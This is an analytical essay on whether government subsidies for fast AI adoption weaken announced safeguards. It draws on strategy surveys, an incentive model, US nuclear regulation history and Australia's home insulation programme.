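# Do national AI strategies that subsidise fast adoption undercut the safeguards they announce?

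## What national AI strategies pay for and what they promise

A national AI strategy is a government document devoted solely to artificial intelligence that sets out a country's goals, spending and principles for the technology. Titles vary ("action plan", "policy framework", "strategic programme"), but the contents have become similar. Governments use them to announce that firms and public offices will adopt AI quickly, and to promise that they will use it ethically and safely. Many governments now also subsidise adoption through grants, vouchers, tax relief and free computing time. Whether these subsidies weaken the promise depends on what they pay for and what safeguards the government has promised.

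The definition above follows *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), which searched 205 countries for national AI strategies. It left out digital strategies that merely include AI, as well as plans for a single sector or ministry. Canada's separate plan for AI in its civil service, for example, does not count.

### From one strategy to 95

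By most accounts, Canada launched the first national AI strategy, in 2017. It put C$125 million into research over five years, chiefly to attract professors and to link three institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The strategy treated ethics as a subject for scholars. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Canada AI Strategy* lists "thought leadership" on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI among the strategy's goals. Because the money went to research and hardly any of it to using AI, safeguards would have had little to cover.

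The *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), describes a second phase that aimed to help businesses develop and use AI. This phase received C$443.8 million from the 2021 budget and another C$174 million in 2024. Technical standards received C$8.6 million of the 2021 sum, about 2%. By June 2026 the government had a target of 60% of businesses using AI by 2034, up from 12%.

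China and Finland also published strategies in 2017. The number of countries with one reached 49 by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with 30 more in preparation. Later adopters are often poorer countries. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, emerging economies produced more than half of the new strategies in 2024. African governments' strategies closely follow the African Union's, and Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with few AI policy staff borrow from the regional template. If they are right, an ethics clause in such a strategy is weak evidence of what that government intends to do.

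### The kinds of adoption subsidy

An adoption subsidy is public money that lowers the cost of using a technology. These subsidies differ in who gets the money and what triggers the payment, which largely determines whether anyone has a chance to ask about safety before the state pays.

Grants and similar project funding are the simplest form of adoption subsidy. Canada's 2026 plan includes C$500 million for regional development agencies to speed up business adoption (ISED, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). Officials normally read applications before awarding grants, so they can attach conditions at that point.

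Under a voucher scheme, a firm chooses a supplier from an official register and the state pays most of the bill. South Korea has run such a scheme since 2020. According to the OECD's *Korea's AI Voucher Programme*, a project can receive up to 200 million won (about US$138,500), and the state covers up to 80% of a small firm's costs. Contributions in kind count towards the firm's share, so the firm may pay only 2% to 5% of the costs in cash. The scheme has funded more than 1,000 projects. Its budget shrank from 98 billion won in 2022 to 27.6 billion in 2025, but the government had by then turned to other AI programmes. In 2026 three ministries announced 11 schemes worth 423 billion won, Digital Today (2026) reported.

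The Korean evaluations show what a government tends to measure when it pays for adoption. An outside study found employment about 6 percentage points higher and sales about 30% higher at firms with vouchers than at similar firms without them, though firms that apply early may be more inventive to begin with. The agency in charge reported gains in productivity, unit cost, delivery times and defect rates. None of these figures covers harm from the AI itself, such as a leaked customer file or a wrongly rejected applicant, so the published results don't show whether the scheme was safe.

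Under payment per installation, the supplier receives money for each job it completes. The closest AI equivalent is a special track of the same Korean programme for very small businesses, again with a ceiling of 200 million won. A supplier applies on behalf of at least ten businesses, delivers a ready-made package including hardware, and then claims its money from the state. The shops and sole traders pay nothing, so they have little financial reason to examine closely what they are getting. The supplier carries the private share of the cost, which gives it some reason to avoid worthless projects.

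Officials usually aren't involved in tax relief until after the purchase. Singapore will let firms deduct 400% of up to S$50,000 of AI spending a year from their taxable income for the tax assessment years 2027 and 2028, according to its Ministry of Finance's *Harness AI as a Strategic Advantage* (2026). A firm that spends the full S$50,000 can deduct S$200,000, which saves it S$34,000 at Singapore's 17% company tax rate, compared with S$8,500 under an ordinary deduction. The state in effect pays an extra S$25,500, about half the price. Firms cannot swap this deduction for cash, so a firm with no profits gains little at the time.

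Britain is spending over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers that academics, public bodies and small firms can use free of charge, according to the G7 (2025). The G7 also lists a €24 million French loan guarantee fund that covers part of banks' risk when they lend for AI projects. A bank's check on whether the borrower can repay doesn't establish whether the AI harms people.

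Finally, a state can provide AI tools directly to individuals. Singapore will give six months of free access to premium AI tools to citizens who take selected training courses, a modest condition that makes them learn something about the tools first.

These sums are not directly comparable, because the Singaporean and Korean figures are ceilings per firm or project, while the British, French and Canadian figures are national totals.

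### From ethics principle to binding rule

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from a technology. The word covers statements of very different strength, and much of the confusion about whether a strategy is "safe" comes from treating them as equally strong.

An ethics principle is a stated value, such as fairness or transparency, that obliges no one to do a particular thing. A safety condition is a requirement that a recipient must meet to get or keep a subsidy. A binding rule is a legal duty that specifies who must comply, from what date, who checks and what the penalty is. For example, "AI systems should be transparent" is a principle. A safety condition might require firms that accept a voucher to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, and to repay the voucher if they do not. A binding rule would require every firm to tell them from a given date, with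 a regulator to check and a fine for firms that do not comply.

The G7's guidance on AI in small firms stays at the level of principle. ISED's *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, which came out of Canada's G7 presidency, calls for "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" adoption and recommends checklists, toolkits and guides. It tells small firms that they will benefit from "seeking to align" with the principles, which sets no requirement that a firm could breach.

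Singapore comes closer to a safety condition. Its Productivity Solutions Grant pays only for software and equipment that the government has approved beforehand. Whether this protects anyone depends on the approval criteria. The grant's stated purpose is productivity, so approval does not necessarily mean that a product is safe.

There are also binding rules. The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses, including predictive policing, since February 2025 and has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. China issued mandatory labelling rules for AI-generated content in March 2025.

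Many safeguards are more specific than principles but not binding by themselves, such as voluntary standards, codes of practice and certificates for trustworthy products. They gain force when laws or funding rules refer to them. A certificate becomes a safety condition when a grant office pays only for certified products. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models matters mostly because it shows companies how to meet duties that the AI Act already imposes.

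A safety condition attached to a grant applies only to the firms that take the money, so it is narrower than a law. But it can take effect much sooner, because a ministry can usually write it into the grant terms without waiting for parliament.

### What 74 strategies contain

Faveri and Bhasin give the fullest count of what governments put in their national AI strategies. Their 74 documents include updated versions of revised strategies but exclude strategies that they could not obtain or that were not in English. They read each document for goals, approaches (the means of reaching the goals) and principles, and built a codebook from the patterns they found. They then reread every document, recorded the sentences that supported each code, and marked each code as present or absent.

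| Element | Type | Documents out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 |
| Building capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Human dignity; diversity and inclusion | Principles | Fewer than 35 each |
| Legislative and regulatory efforts | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
| Public consultation | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
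| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
| National security | Goal | 15 |

In the table, 68 documents endorse ethical use and at most 29 list legislative or regulatory efforts among their approaches, so at least 39, more than half, endorse the principle without listing such efforts. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", meaning the adoption of ethical language without commitments of equal substance, and they expect it to reduce public trust in governments.

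The warning is reasonable, but the count does not prove that the washing has happened. A strategy gets a 1 for a passing sentence as well as for a funded law. A country marked 0 may still have rules. For example, an EU member may not mention legislation because the AI Act already applies to it. The language filter also excludes a good part of the world. The article reports 11 exclusions for language, but its country list marks 20 strategies as written in another language, including most of those from Spanish-speaking Latin America. The sample is old for such a fast-moving field, with only 17 of the 74 documents dating from 2024 or 2025 and 18 from 2019.

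The study's codebook has codes for AI in the public sector and for investment in AI businesses, but none for subsidies to firms that adopt AI. The study therefore cannot show how many of the 74 governments pay for adoption, or whether those that pay legislate less.

An earlier analysis, of 31 strategies from 2017 to 2021, is useful mainly as history. It combined hand coding with topic modelling, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together, and sorted countries by whether their strategies leaned towards development, control or promotion. It put most EU members under control; China, Japan, South Korea and Russia under development; and Britain, the United States and Singapore under promotion. Only six of the strategies made financial support a key goal in its own right, so the question of whether subsidies undercut safeguards had barely come up. "Control" was a broad category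 that included data policy and national security, so a plan to open public datasets to AI developers counted towards it just as a plan to regulate those developers did.

A newer text analysis, Antoine and Chalmers's *How countries write their AI futures*, scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes, including ethics, regulation, growth and innovation. It grouped Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Sweden in the same growth-oriented cluster as the United States. The EU's AI Act applies in all five European countries, while the United States has no comparable federal statute, so strategies with a similar emphasis can accompany different legal safeguards.

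### Three meanings of "undercut"

Governments respond to the charge that speed undercuts safety by arguing that each helps the other. Canada's 2026 strategy calls trust the foundation of broad adoption, but it also reports that 78% of firms not using AI see no benefit in it for what they sell, which no privacy law would change. To test the governments' claim, it helps to separate three meanings of "undercut".

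A government may drop a safeguard. On 23 January 2025 a US executive order rescinded earlier federal directives on AI, with the stated aim of removing regulatory barriers. Dropping a safeguard leaves a dated public record, so it is easy to spot, but the cause is harder to establish. In this case a new president had taken office three days earlier, and the timing alone does not show that spending on adoption contributed to the decision.

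A government may start paying a subsidy before the related safeguard applies. Comparing the date when recipients can first draw the subsidy with the date when the duty first binds them shows whether this has happened. Canada's plan, for instance, commits money to business adoption while new privacy and online safety laws have yet to be introduced. The delay may do little harm if most of the money is also paid out slowly.

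A safeguard may also remain in force while checks fail to keep up with growing use. If the share of Canadian businesses using AI rose from 12% to 60% and the number of inspectors stayed the same, each inspector would face five times as many users, and the share of users checked would fall to a fifth of its former level. Harm per user need not rise, since good inspectors choose the riskiest cases. Total incidents could rise even if each use were as safe as before, because there would be more use. The better measures are the share of uses that someone independent has checked and the share found faulty.

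A principle that was never made a duty is weak whether or not the state pays for adoption. Calling it undercut requires some evidence that the subsidy or the rush to adopt made it weaker than it would otherwise have been. The following sections test for all three, first in older subsidy programmes whose results are known and then in the AI schemes of 2025 and 2026.

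## How to tell whether paying for speed will weaken a safeguard

A subsidy can weaken a safeguard even if nobody repeals it. Firms have limited staff and time, so if the state rewards them only for adopting AI quickly, they may put less of both into adopting it carefully. Whether they do depends on how much speed and care compete for the same staff and time, which economists can model fairly simply.

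### Rewarding what is easy to count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone with several duties when it can measure only some of them. For example, they considered schools that pay teachers by their pupils' scores in basic skills tests. Teachers then have reason to spend more time on those skills, and critics of such schemes expected them to spend less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may turn out more pieces of worse quality or, where inspectors watch quality closely, neglect the shared machines. Such pay makes people work harder, but it also steers their attention towards whatever the employer measures.

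An adoption subsidy can weaken a safeguard when officials pay per licence or installation. They can count licences from a spreadsheet, but someone has to inspect the firm to find out whether it tested what its chatbot does with customer files.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's full model includes risk and noisy measurement, but a small version shows the effect. A firm picks a level of speed, *s*, and a level of care, *c*, to maximise

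b·s + g·c − ½(s² + c²) − k·s·c

Here *b* is what the firm gains from each unit of speed, including any subsidy, and *g* is what it gains from each unit of care, including fewer lawsuits, happier customers and any reward or penalty from the state. The squared terms are the cost of effort, which rises faster the more the firm does. The last term, with *k* between −1 and 1, is the cost of doing both at once. A positive *k* means that more of one makes the other more costly, for instance because the same two engineers have to connect the new tool and test it.

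The firm adds speed until the last unit costs as much as it brings in, and does the same with care. That gives b = s + k·c and g = c + k·s, and solving the pair gives

s = (b − k·g)/(1 − k²) and c = (g − k·b)/(1 − k²)

With *k* at 0.5, the results look like this:

| Situation | Reward for speed (b) | Reward for care (g) | Speed (s) | Care (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small subsidy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
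| Large subsidy | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Large subsidy with a safety condition | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

The large subsidy cuts care by three quarters, even though the reward for each unit of care is unchanged. If the reward for speed, *b*, rose to 1.2, care would fall to zero. Under the large subsidy, a safety condition that raises the reward for care, *g*, to 0.9 brings care back to 0.53, and the firm still keeps three quarters of the extra speed. In general, restoring care requires its reward to rise by *k* times the increase in the reward for speed, and the firm keeps a share 1 − *k*² of the speed gain. When speed and care conflict severely, with *k* at 0.9, that share is only about a fifth. Safety conditions therefore remove most of the speed gain for some uses of AI and very little for others.

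If *k* is zero, care stays at 0.6 whatever the subsidy. If *k* is negative, speed and care help each other and the subsidy raises both. With *k* at −0.5, the same increase in *b* raises care from 1.07 to 1.47. A negative *k* is plausible where a subsidy replaces an old system with one that has built-in access logs, because the logs help staff fix faults quickly and show who looked at what.

These figures are totals, though. If *s* is the number of uses, care per use falls even when *k* is zero, because the same 0.6 of care has to cover 1 unit of use instead of 0.4. That hardly matters for precautions such as access rules, which a firm writes once for any number of users. It matters more for reading a sample of the chatbot's answers, because that work grows with the number of answers.

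The state also has a reason to pay less for speed than speed is worth. Suppose a unit of speed is worth 1 to society and a unit of care is worth 1.2, of which the firm itself gains 0.6. If *k* is 0.5, the best reward for speed is 0.7, which is the value of speed minus *k* times the 0.6 that the firm ignores. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's general version, the best reward can even be negative. But if the state can reward care at its full value of 1.2, it can go back to paying 1 for speed, and society does better than with the smaller subsidy.

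A state can reward care only if someone can measure it. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to building contracts. Homeowners seldom offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive, while commercial clients often do. Commercial building is more standardised, so the client can specify and check quality, and a bonus for speed does little damage. They concede that homeowners may instead avoid bonuses because they keep changing the design. By the same logic, paying for speed is safer for AI products that have an agreed test than for those that have none. An employer who can't measure a task can also protect it by restricting the activities that compete with it. Similarly, a grant office that can't judge how carefully firms use AI can still refuse to pay for uses where carelessness would hurt someone.

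Nobody can read *k* directly from a strategy document, and the 1991 evidence doesn't settle it for AI because it concerns sales staff and fast-food franchises, but a reader can still make a reasonable guess. If the same people would install and test the system, *k* is probably positive, meaning that paying for speed would weaken testing. A grant that lapses at the end of the financial year raises *k* further, because those people then have less time for both jobs.

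### Harm without careless firms

A generous subsidy can also increase harm by attracting inexperienced suppliers, even if every existing firm stays as careful as before. Suppose experienced suppliers handle 10,000 jobs a year and get 2% wrong, and a subsidy draws in newcomers who handle another 20,000 and get 8% wrong. The fault rate, meaning the share of jobs that turn out defective or harmful, rises from 2% to 6%, and the number of faulty jobs rises from 200 to 1,800. Rewarding care does little here, since the newcomers may not know what care involves. An entry test for suppliers would do more. Home insulation subsidies, the subject of the next section, raised this problem.

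Safety checks can fall behind the volume of work to be checked, and the body that promotes a technology may also be the one that checks it. Both happened with nuclear power in the United States. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran the weapons programme, to encourage commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock (2010) describe what followed in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*. They were historians at the AEC's successor, which gave them some reason to see the old arrangement as flawed, but they also give the AEC's regulators a good deal of credit.

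From 1955 the AEC offered power companies something very like an adoption subsidy: free research in its laboratories, contracts for further research and seven years' free use of nuclear fuel. The first application came in 1956, for an advanced "fast breeder" reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert safety committee reported that it had too little information to be sure that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the application was under review, the AEC's chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". Harold Vance, one of the majority, said they were doing "something that we ordinarily would not do" because waiting might delay a very important programme. When the governor of Michigan asked for the safety committee's report, the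 AEC refused.

Ten years later the problem was the number of reactors. Power companies bought four in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, so each employee had between four and five times as many cases. No reactor could go ahead without a permit, so a queue formed. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and the industry complained bitterly. In a scheme that pays first and inspects later, there is no queue to complain about, and the same shortage of staff instead lowers the inspection rate, the share of subsidised installations that someone independent has checked. Companies were also ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when operators had run nothing above about 200.

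The AEC also moved funds from research on the safety of existing reactor types to the development of fast breeders. In small-scale tests of emergency cooling in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The test rig was a poor copy of a real reactor, so this didn't prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, while it was seeking political support for the breeder.

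Congress finally split the agency with the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, which declares it in the public interest to separate licensing from the AEC's other work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975. According to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power both wanted the split, but for different reasons. President Nixon mainly wanted plants licensed faster.

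The record shows that officials who wanted reactors built found it easier to assume that safety questions would resolve themselves, but not that the AEC's double role injured anyone. Walker and Wellock credit the AEC with two decades of conscientious regulation, and separating the two jobs did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. After the 1956 row, the committee's staff also gave a practical reason for keeping the jobs together, which was that they doubted a purely regulatory agency could recruit enough experts. A small country with only a few AI specialists faces the same difficulty today.

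The nuclear case also includes a subsidy that strengthened a safeguard. In 1957 the industry badly wanted the government to insure it against accidents. Senator Clinton Anderson, who had led the criticism of the Detroit permit, used the insurance bill to require the AEC to publish its safety committee's reports on licence applications and hold public hearings on the applications. The AEC disliked these requirements but accepted them because it wanted the $500 million of cover.

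### The case for speed

Slow adoption also does harm, because people go without the technology's benefits and whatever it would have replaced stays in use. Power companies in the 1960s bought reactors partly because coal plants were fouling the air, so each month in the licensing queue prolonged pollution that no safety report counted. Fear of liability can also stop useful work. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a finding that patents on implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law.

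Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, says that the costs of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without real use. If that is right, a government that waits until it understands the harms may wait a long time and learn little.

Business groups add that safety and speed go together. In November 2026 the British Chambers of Commerce published a collection of essays on AI adoption, in which its director general, Shevaun Haviland, called on firms to adopt AI "faster, more deeply and more widely". But the collection's introduction lists trust among the things successful adoption depends on, and Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, counts regulation and the capacity to enforce it among the conditions for success.

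The history of nuclear power gives some support for a link between trust and adoption. In 1971 James Schlesinger, the new chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told power companies that their growth depended on a safe product and on public confidence in it. After the Three Mile Island accident, a poll found for the first time that more people opposed new plants than supported them. But utilities had placed their last orders in 1978, the year before the accident, so lost trust cannot be the only reason orders stopped.

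Even where the link is real, it may not make firms careful. Firms share the public's trust in AI, so a firm that skips its tests saves the full cost of testing while other firms bear most of the loss of trust. In the small model, shared trust adds very little to any single firm's *g*. It is therefore a good argument for a rule that binds every firm, rather than for leaving care to the market.

### How long to wait

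The most careful argument for gradual adoption comes from Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model every sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and nobody knows at the start whether it will. If it does, some of the sectors already using it cannot switch back. A sensible planner therefore adopts it in a sector only when

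extra output now > chance of disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck

As years pass without a disaster, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming and lets more sectors adopt the new technology, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. In the worked example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, half of the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. The estimated chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

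In this model, faster progress justifies slower adoption because damage grows with capability, which makes it worse to be stuck with the technology. Rapid growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters less. Where the damage would be small relative to a sector's output, the result reverses and faster progress justifies faster adoption.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms left alone adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, because a use that might be disastrous for a democracy, such as disinformation, might be profitable for a social media company. A single tax on AI use would slow every sector but leave the order unchanged, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a ban on AI use in high-damage sectors until a set date. They don't discuss subsidies, but a flat adoption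 subsidy is a single tax in reverse, and it brings adoption forward in every sector, including those that should adopt last.

The numbers are only illustrative, and they are sensitive to how long a disaster takes to show itself. If that takes two years on average instead of 20, the same formula gives full adoption in about 12 years. Gans attacks a different assumption in the model, that society learns simply because time passes, at the same rate whether one sector uses AI or all of them do. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread, but they grant that early adoption might speed up learning.

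Gans builds a two-period model in which using AI can reveal whether it is harmful. If it is, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. He compares cases where society can and cannot undo adoption, and learning from use with learning in a laboratory. The table puts numbers into his model. AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, damage of 3. The second period counts for 0.9 of the first. Without learning, a planner would adopt fully at a 25% chance of harm (a net gain of 0.25) and not at all at 35% (a net loss of 0.05).

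| How the regulator learns | Can society undo adoption? | Share to adopt at once if the chance of harm is 25% | Share if it is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From use | Yes | All | All |
| From use | No | 78% | 46% |
| In a laboratory | Yes | All | None |
| In a laboratory | No | All, or none if the laboratory would catch a harm more than 56% of the time | None |

(The shares come from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 manuscript, whose printed solution for the 78% and 46% cases contains an algebra slip.)

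The two models don't really contradict each other. They make different factual assumptions about how people find out about harm and whether they can go back afterwards. If people learn in the laboratory and nobody can undo adoption, Gans reproduces the case for waiting. When people learn from use, even a pessimist should adopt somewhat, because a period of loss provides information.

If an AI tool injures one user in 100, a trial with 300 users has a 95% chance of producing at least one case, so there's no need to subsidise 30,000 users to find the harm. Learning about harms is a good argument for mass adoption only when they appear at scale, such as a change in how pupils study, and those are often the hardest to reverse. Gans thinks a laboratory would miss the slow effects of AI on teaching, while Acemoglu and Lensman fear that schools could not get rid of it even after discovering that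 it harmed learning. They may both be right, in which case the 46% row applies, and a government should neither flood schools with AI nor keep it out.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a trial, and after a trial either release it or withdraw it. They argue that taxes alone would not work well because a regulator cannot see what developers believe about the risks.

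Gans's argument also depends on somebody noticing the harm. Before the Three Mile Island accident, other American plants had suffered similar malfunctions, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up an office to review operating data only after the accident. Published evaluations of South Korea's AI vouchers leave out harm, so the vouchers could spread AI for years without the government learning much about its dangers. A government that defends a subsidy by saying it will learn from use should be able to name the office that collects incident reports.

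### Six questions to put to a plan

Most strategies don't give enough detail to estimate *k* or a fault rate, but a reader can still ask six questions about any safeguard a plan announces.

1. **Who has to do something?** A safeguard should name the supplier, the firm that uses the system or a public office. A bare ethics principle names none of them.

2. **From what date?** Compare it with the first day of payment. A duty that starts two years later does nothing for the systems that firms install in between, unless it also covers systems already in use.

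3. **Who checks?** The AEC's record is a reason to look at what else the checker does. If a ministry has promised a target for adoption and also inspects the adopters, each failed inspection counts against its own target. An inspector whom the supplier hires and pays has a similar problem.

4. **With what budget?** Divide it by the cost of a check, then by the number of recipients. A budget of £1 million at £500 a visit pays for 2,000 visits. With 100,000 subsidised firms, that is an inspection rate of 2%. Choosing the riskiest firms improves on that average only if inspectors know which ones those are.

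5. **With what penalty?** Multiply it by the chance of getting caught. For a firm with a £10,000 grant and a 2% chance of inspection, the threat of losing the grant is worth £200. If proper testing costs £1,000, a firm that cares only about money will skip it. Many firms care about more than that, but a plan that relies on their conscience has left *g* where it was.

6. **Does payment depend on it?** If the money goes out before anyone checks, the state has to recover it afterwards, sometimes from a supplier that has closed. If the firm gets paid only once it has shown that the system meets the requirement, it has a reason to produce the evidence, and the state doesn't have to chase anyone. This only works if the evidence means something. A box that every applicant ticks adds paperwork and leaves care alone, which is why the American subsidies for electronic health records are worth a close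 look later on.

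## What home insulation subsidies in Australia and Britain show about fast rollouts

Australia and Britain have both subsidised home insulation on a large scale, and inspectors in both countries later checked the work. Australia's Home Insulation Program ran for a year from February 2009, with so few entry rules that almost anyone could take part. Britain's current scheme started in 2022 with a formal quality system already in place. Both went badly wrong, so a lack of rules can't be the whole explanation.

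### Five months to design a A$2.8 billion programme

On 3 February 2009, the Australian government announced it would spend A$2.8 billion on ceiling insulation over two and a half years, as part of a A$42 billion plan to keep the economy going during the global financial crisis. The programme's main aim was to create jobs for less skilled building workers, and its second was to save energy. About 40% of homes had no insulation at the time.

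The prime minister's department drew up the proposal in a hurry and hardly consulted the environment department, which had to run it, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Home Insulation Program* (2010). Padula (2017), in *Best Laid Plans*, adds that officials doing the first design work were told not to consult industry. The environment department later consulted installers and state governments. It wanted five years for the rollout because its computer systems were weak and it was already behind with other programmes. The government refused, since money spread over five years would do little against a recession. The department had to be ready by 1 July but did not settle how the programme would work until early April.

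Until July, under a temporary arrangement, householders paid the installer, claimed back up to A$1,600 and waited up to eight weeks while officials checked the claim. The department paid 73,005 of these rebates, or about 3,500 a week. From 1 July installers claimed the money themselves, through the agency that pays Australians' health benefits, and most householders paid nothing. The average then rose to about 37,000 payments a week.

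A householder who has to pay A$1,600 upfront has a reason to ask who will install the insulation. The new system removed that reason and let an installer submit any number of claims. The department still expected householders to check the quality of the work, which few people can do in a dark roof space even when they have paid for it.

The entry rules were loose too. Only supervisors had to show competence, and they could do so through industry experience, a qualification in an approved trade or an insulation course. The department helped to develop a national training course but didn't make it compulsory. Only South Australia licensed installers, according to coverage of the later royal commission by Crikey, an Australian news site. About 200 firms had worked in the trade before the programme, and 10,834 registered for it. Demand peaked at almost two and a half times the forecast, and the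 government had to bring forward nearly A$1 billion from later years' budgets.

Officials had some warning of these problems. In April 2009 the department's risk assessment, which covered fire, safety, fraud and its own lack of capacity, listed 18 extreme or high risks. State officials warned it the same month that so much new demand would bring in unskilled labour and poor work. The department's *Risk Register FINAL*, which predates the July launch, describes the scale of the task as "new to Department". The department planned to deal with these risks mostly by inspecting roofs after the work was done. But most of the inspection programme began only in mid-August, six weeks after direct payments started, and staff numbers didn't reach the planned level until December.

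On 14 August 2009 Australia's environment minister, Peter Garrett, wrote to the prime minister about substandard work by newcomers to the industry, and three days later a cabinet committee approved more inspections and tighter rules for installers. From September supervisors had to prove their competence. But claims came in far faster than the department could follow them up, and by November the backlog of safety, quality and fraud cases had overwhelmed it.

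Four young installers died between October 2009 and February 2010, three by electrocution and one from heat exhaustion. The greatest electrical danger came from reflective foil, which conducts electricity. *Other issues affecting program outcomes*, a chapter of the Parliament of Australia's 2010 Senate inquiry report, explains that old cables with worn sheaths, or a metal staple driven through a hidden cable, can make foil live. New Zealand had already excluded foil from a similar programme, partly because three people had died there in 2007 while fitting it under their own floors. Australia banned foil from its programme in early February 2010 and closed the programme on 19 February.

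### One roof in 80

By March 2010 inspectors had checked 13,808 of about 1.1 million roofs, or 1.25%, and found deficiencies in about 29% of those they checked. Quality faults, such as split or missing batts (slabs of insulating material), affected 18.5% of the inspected roofs. The other deficiencies ranged from safety hazards to roofs where the installer had taken the money and fitted nothing.

The 29% may overstate the true fault rate because inspectors picked some roofs at random and others on suspicion, but it's unlikely to be far off. Architecture & Design's *Government to end of insulation safety inspections* reports that a later analysis of a very large sample of safety inspections found that 24% of dwellings failed building standards. Dangerous faults were rarer, and the Senate inquiry reported fire hazards in 7.6% of about 15,000 homes that inspectors had targeted.

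If inspectors had chosen all 13,808 roofs at random, they could have measured the fault rate to within one percentage point. With a few hundred random inspections, the department could have found out in the first month that something was wrong. But 13,808 inspections were a very weak deterrent, because they averaged about 1.3 per firm, while the average firm insulated about 100 roofs. A firm that botched 30% of its jobs would have a 70% chance of passing a single random inspection. The consequences of failing were also small. The main penalty was removal from the register, and only 0.7% of the firms that left the register did so because they had broken the programme's terms.

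More inspectors would not have saved the men who died, either, because an inspector who visits a finished roof can find a staple through a cable only after somebody has put it there. Inspection also came too late for many householders. Of the fires that the fire brigade attended, 43% started within ten days of installation.

The government expected to spend A$424 million on checking and repairing the work, or 29 cents for every dollar of the A$1.45 billion it had paid out since July. Inspectors had foil removed from 36% of the first 1,526 homes they visited under the main foil safety programme. Some of the danger was older than the subsidies, since 17% of homes checked for foil already had electrical defects. The Australian National Audit Office also cites estimates that the subsidies created 6,000 to 10,000 short-lived jobs and would save enough energy to cut Australia's annual greenhouse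 gas emissions by about 0.4%, before allowing for the faulty work.

### What the coroner and the royal commission found

The Guardian's *Insulation scheme inquiry unlikely to investigate claimed link to house fires* (2014) reports that a Queensland coroner found the rushed rollout had been a significant factor in the deaths of the three men who died there. In August 2014, a royal commission under Ian Hanger concluded that none of the four deaths would have occurred if the government had designed and run the programme properly, according to The Conversation's *Royal Commission says insulation deaths were fault of the government's program*.

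Hanger blamed more than haste, calling the causes "multifactorial" and listing seven failings, according to the news summary *Royal Commission Says Home Insulation Program Was Poorly Planned And Poorly Implemented* (2014). These included the conflict between insulating 2.2 million homes and stimulating the economy, and an environment department ill-equipped for a programme of that size and complexity. He also criticised the decision to permit foil insulation.

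A second article, The Conversation's *Insulation royal commission exposes fatal market flaws*, treats the choice of business model as one of the commission's two crucial findings. According to the article, the government handed the programme to start-up firms when it offered an easy rebate, and public servants lost control of it. If that's right, the same model would still have been dangerous with a later start date. Haste and the business model are hard to separate as explanations here, because the government chose to pay installers directly largely to go faster.

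The commission was politically charged because a government of the opposing party had set it up. But the majority on the Australian Senate inquiry had reached much the same view of the haste in 2010, concluding in its report that the rapid rollout caused "a huge influx of inexperienced installers". Senators who dissented from its recommendations stressed the programme's achievements, but they too accepted that the department had been short of resources and had underestimated how many installers would break the rules.

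### The dispute over fires

Defenders of the programme have one strong argument, that it may have made insulation fires less likely per home. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, analysed the inspection results and fire records. According to Grog's Gamut's *Shouting fire in a pre-Budget theatre* (2011), CSIRO found about 2.4 fire incidents a year per 100,000 homes with insulation that was at least a year old and predated the programme. For homes insulated under the programme, it expected about 2.5 a year after the first twelve months, falling to 2.2 once safety inspectors had finished. The Guardian reported a later figure of 1.07.

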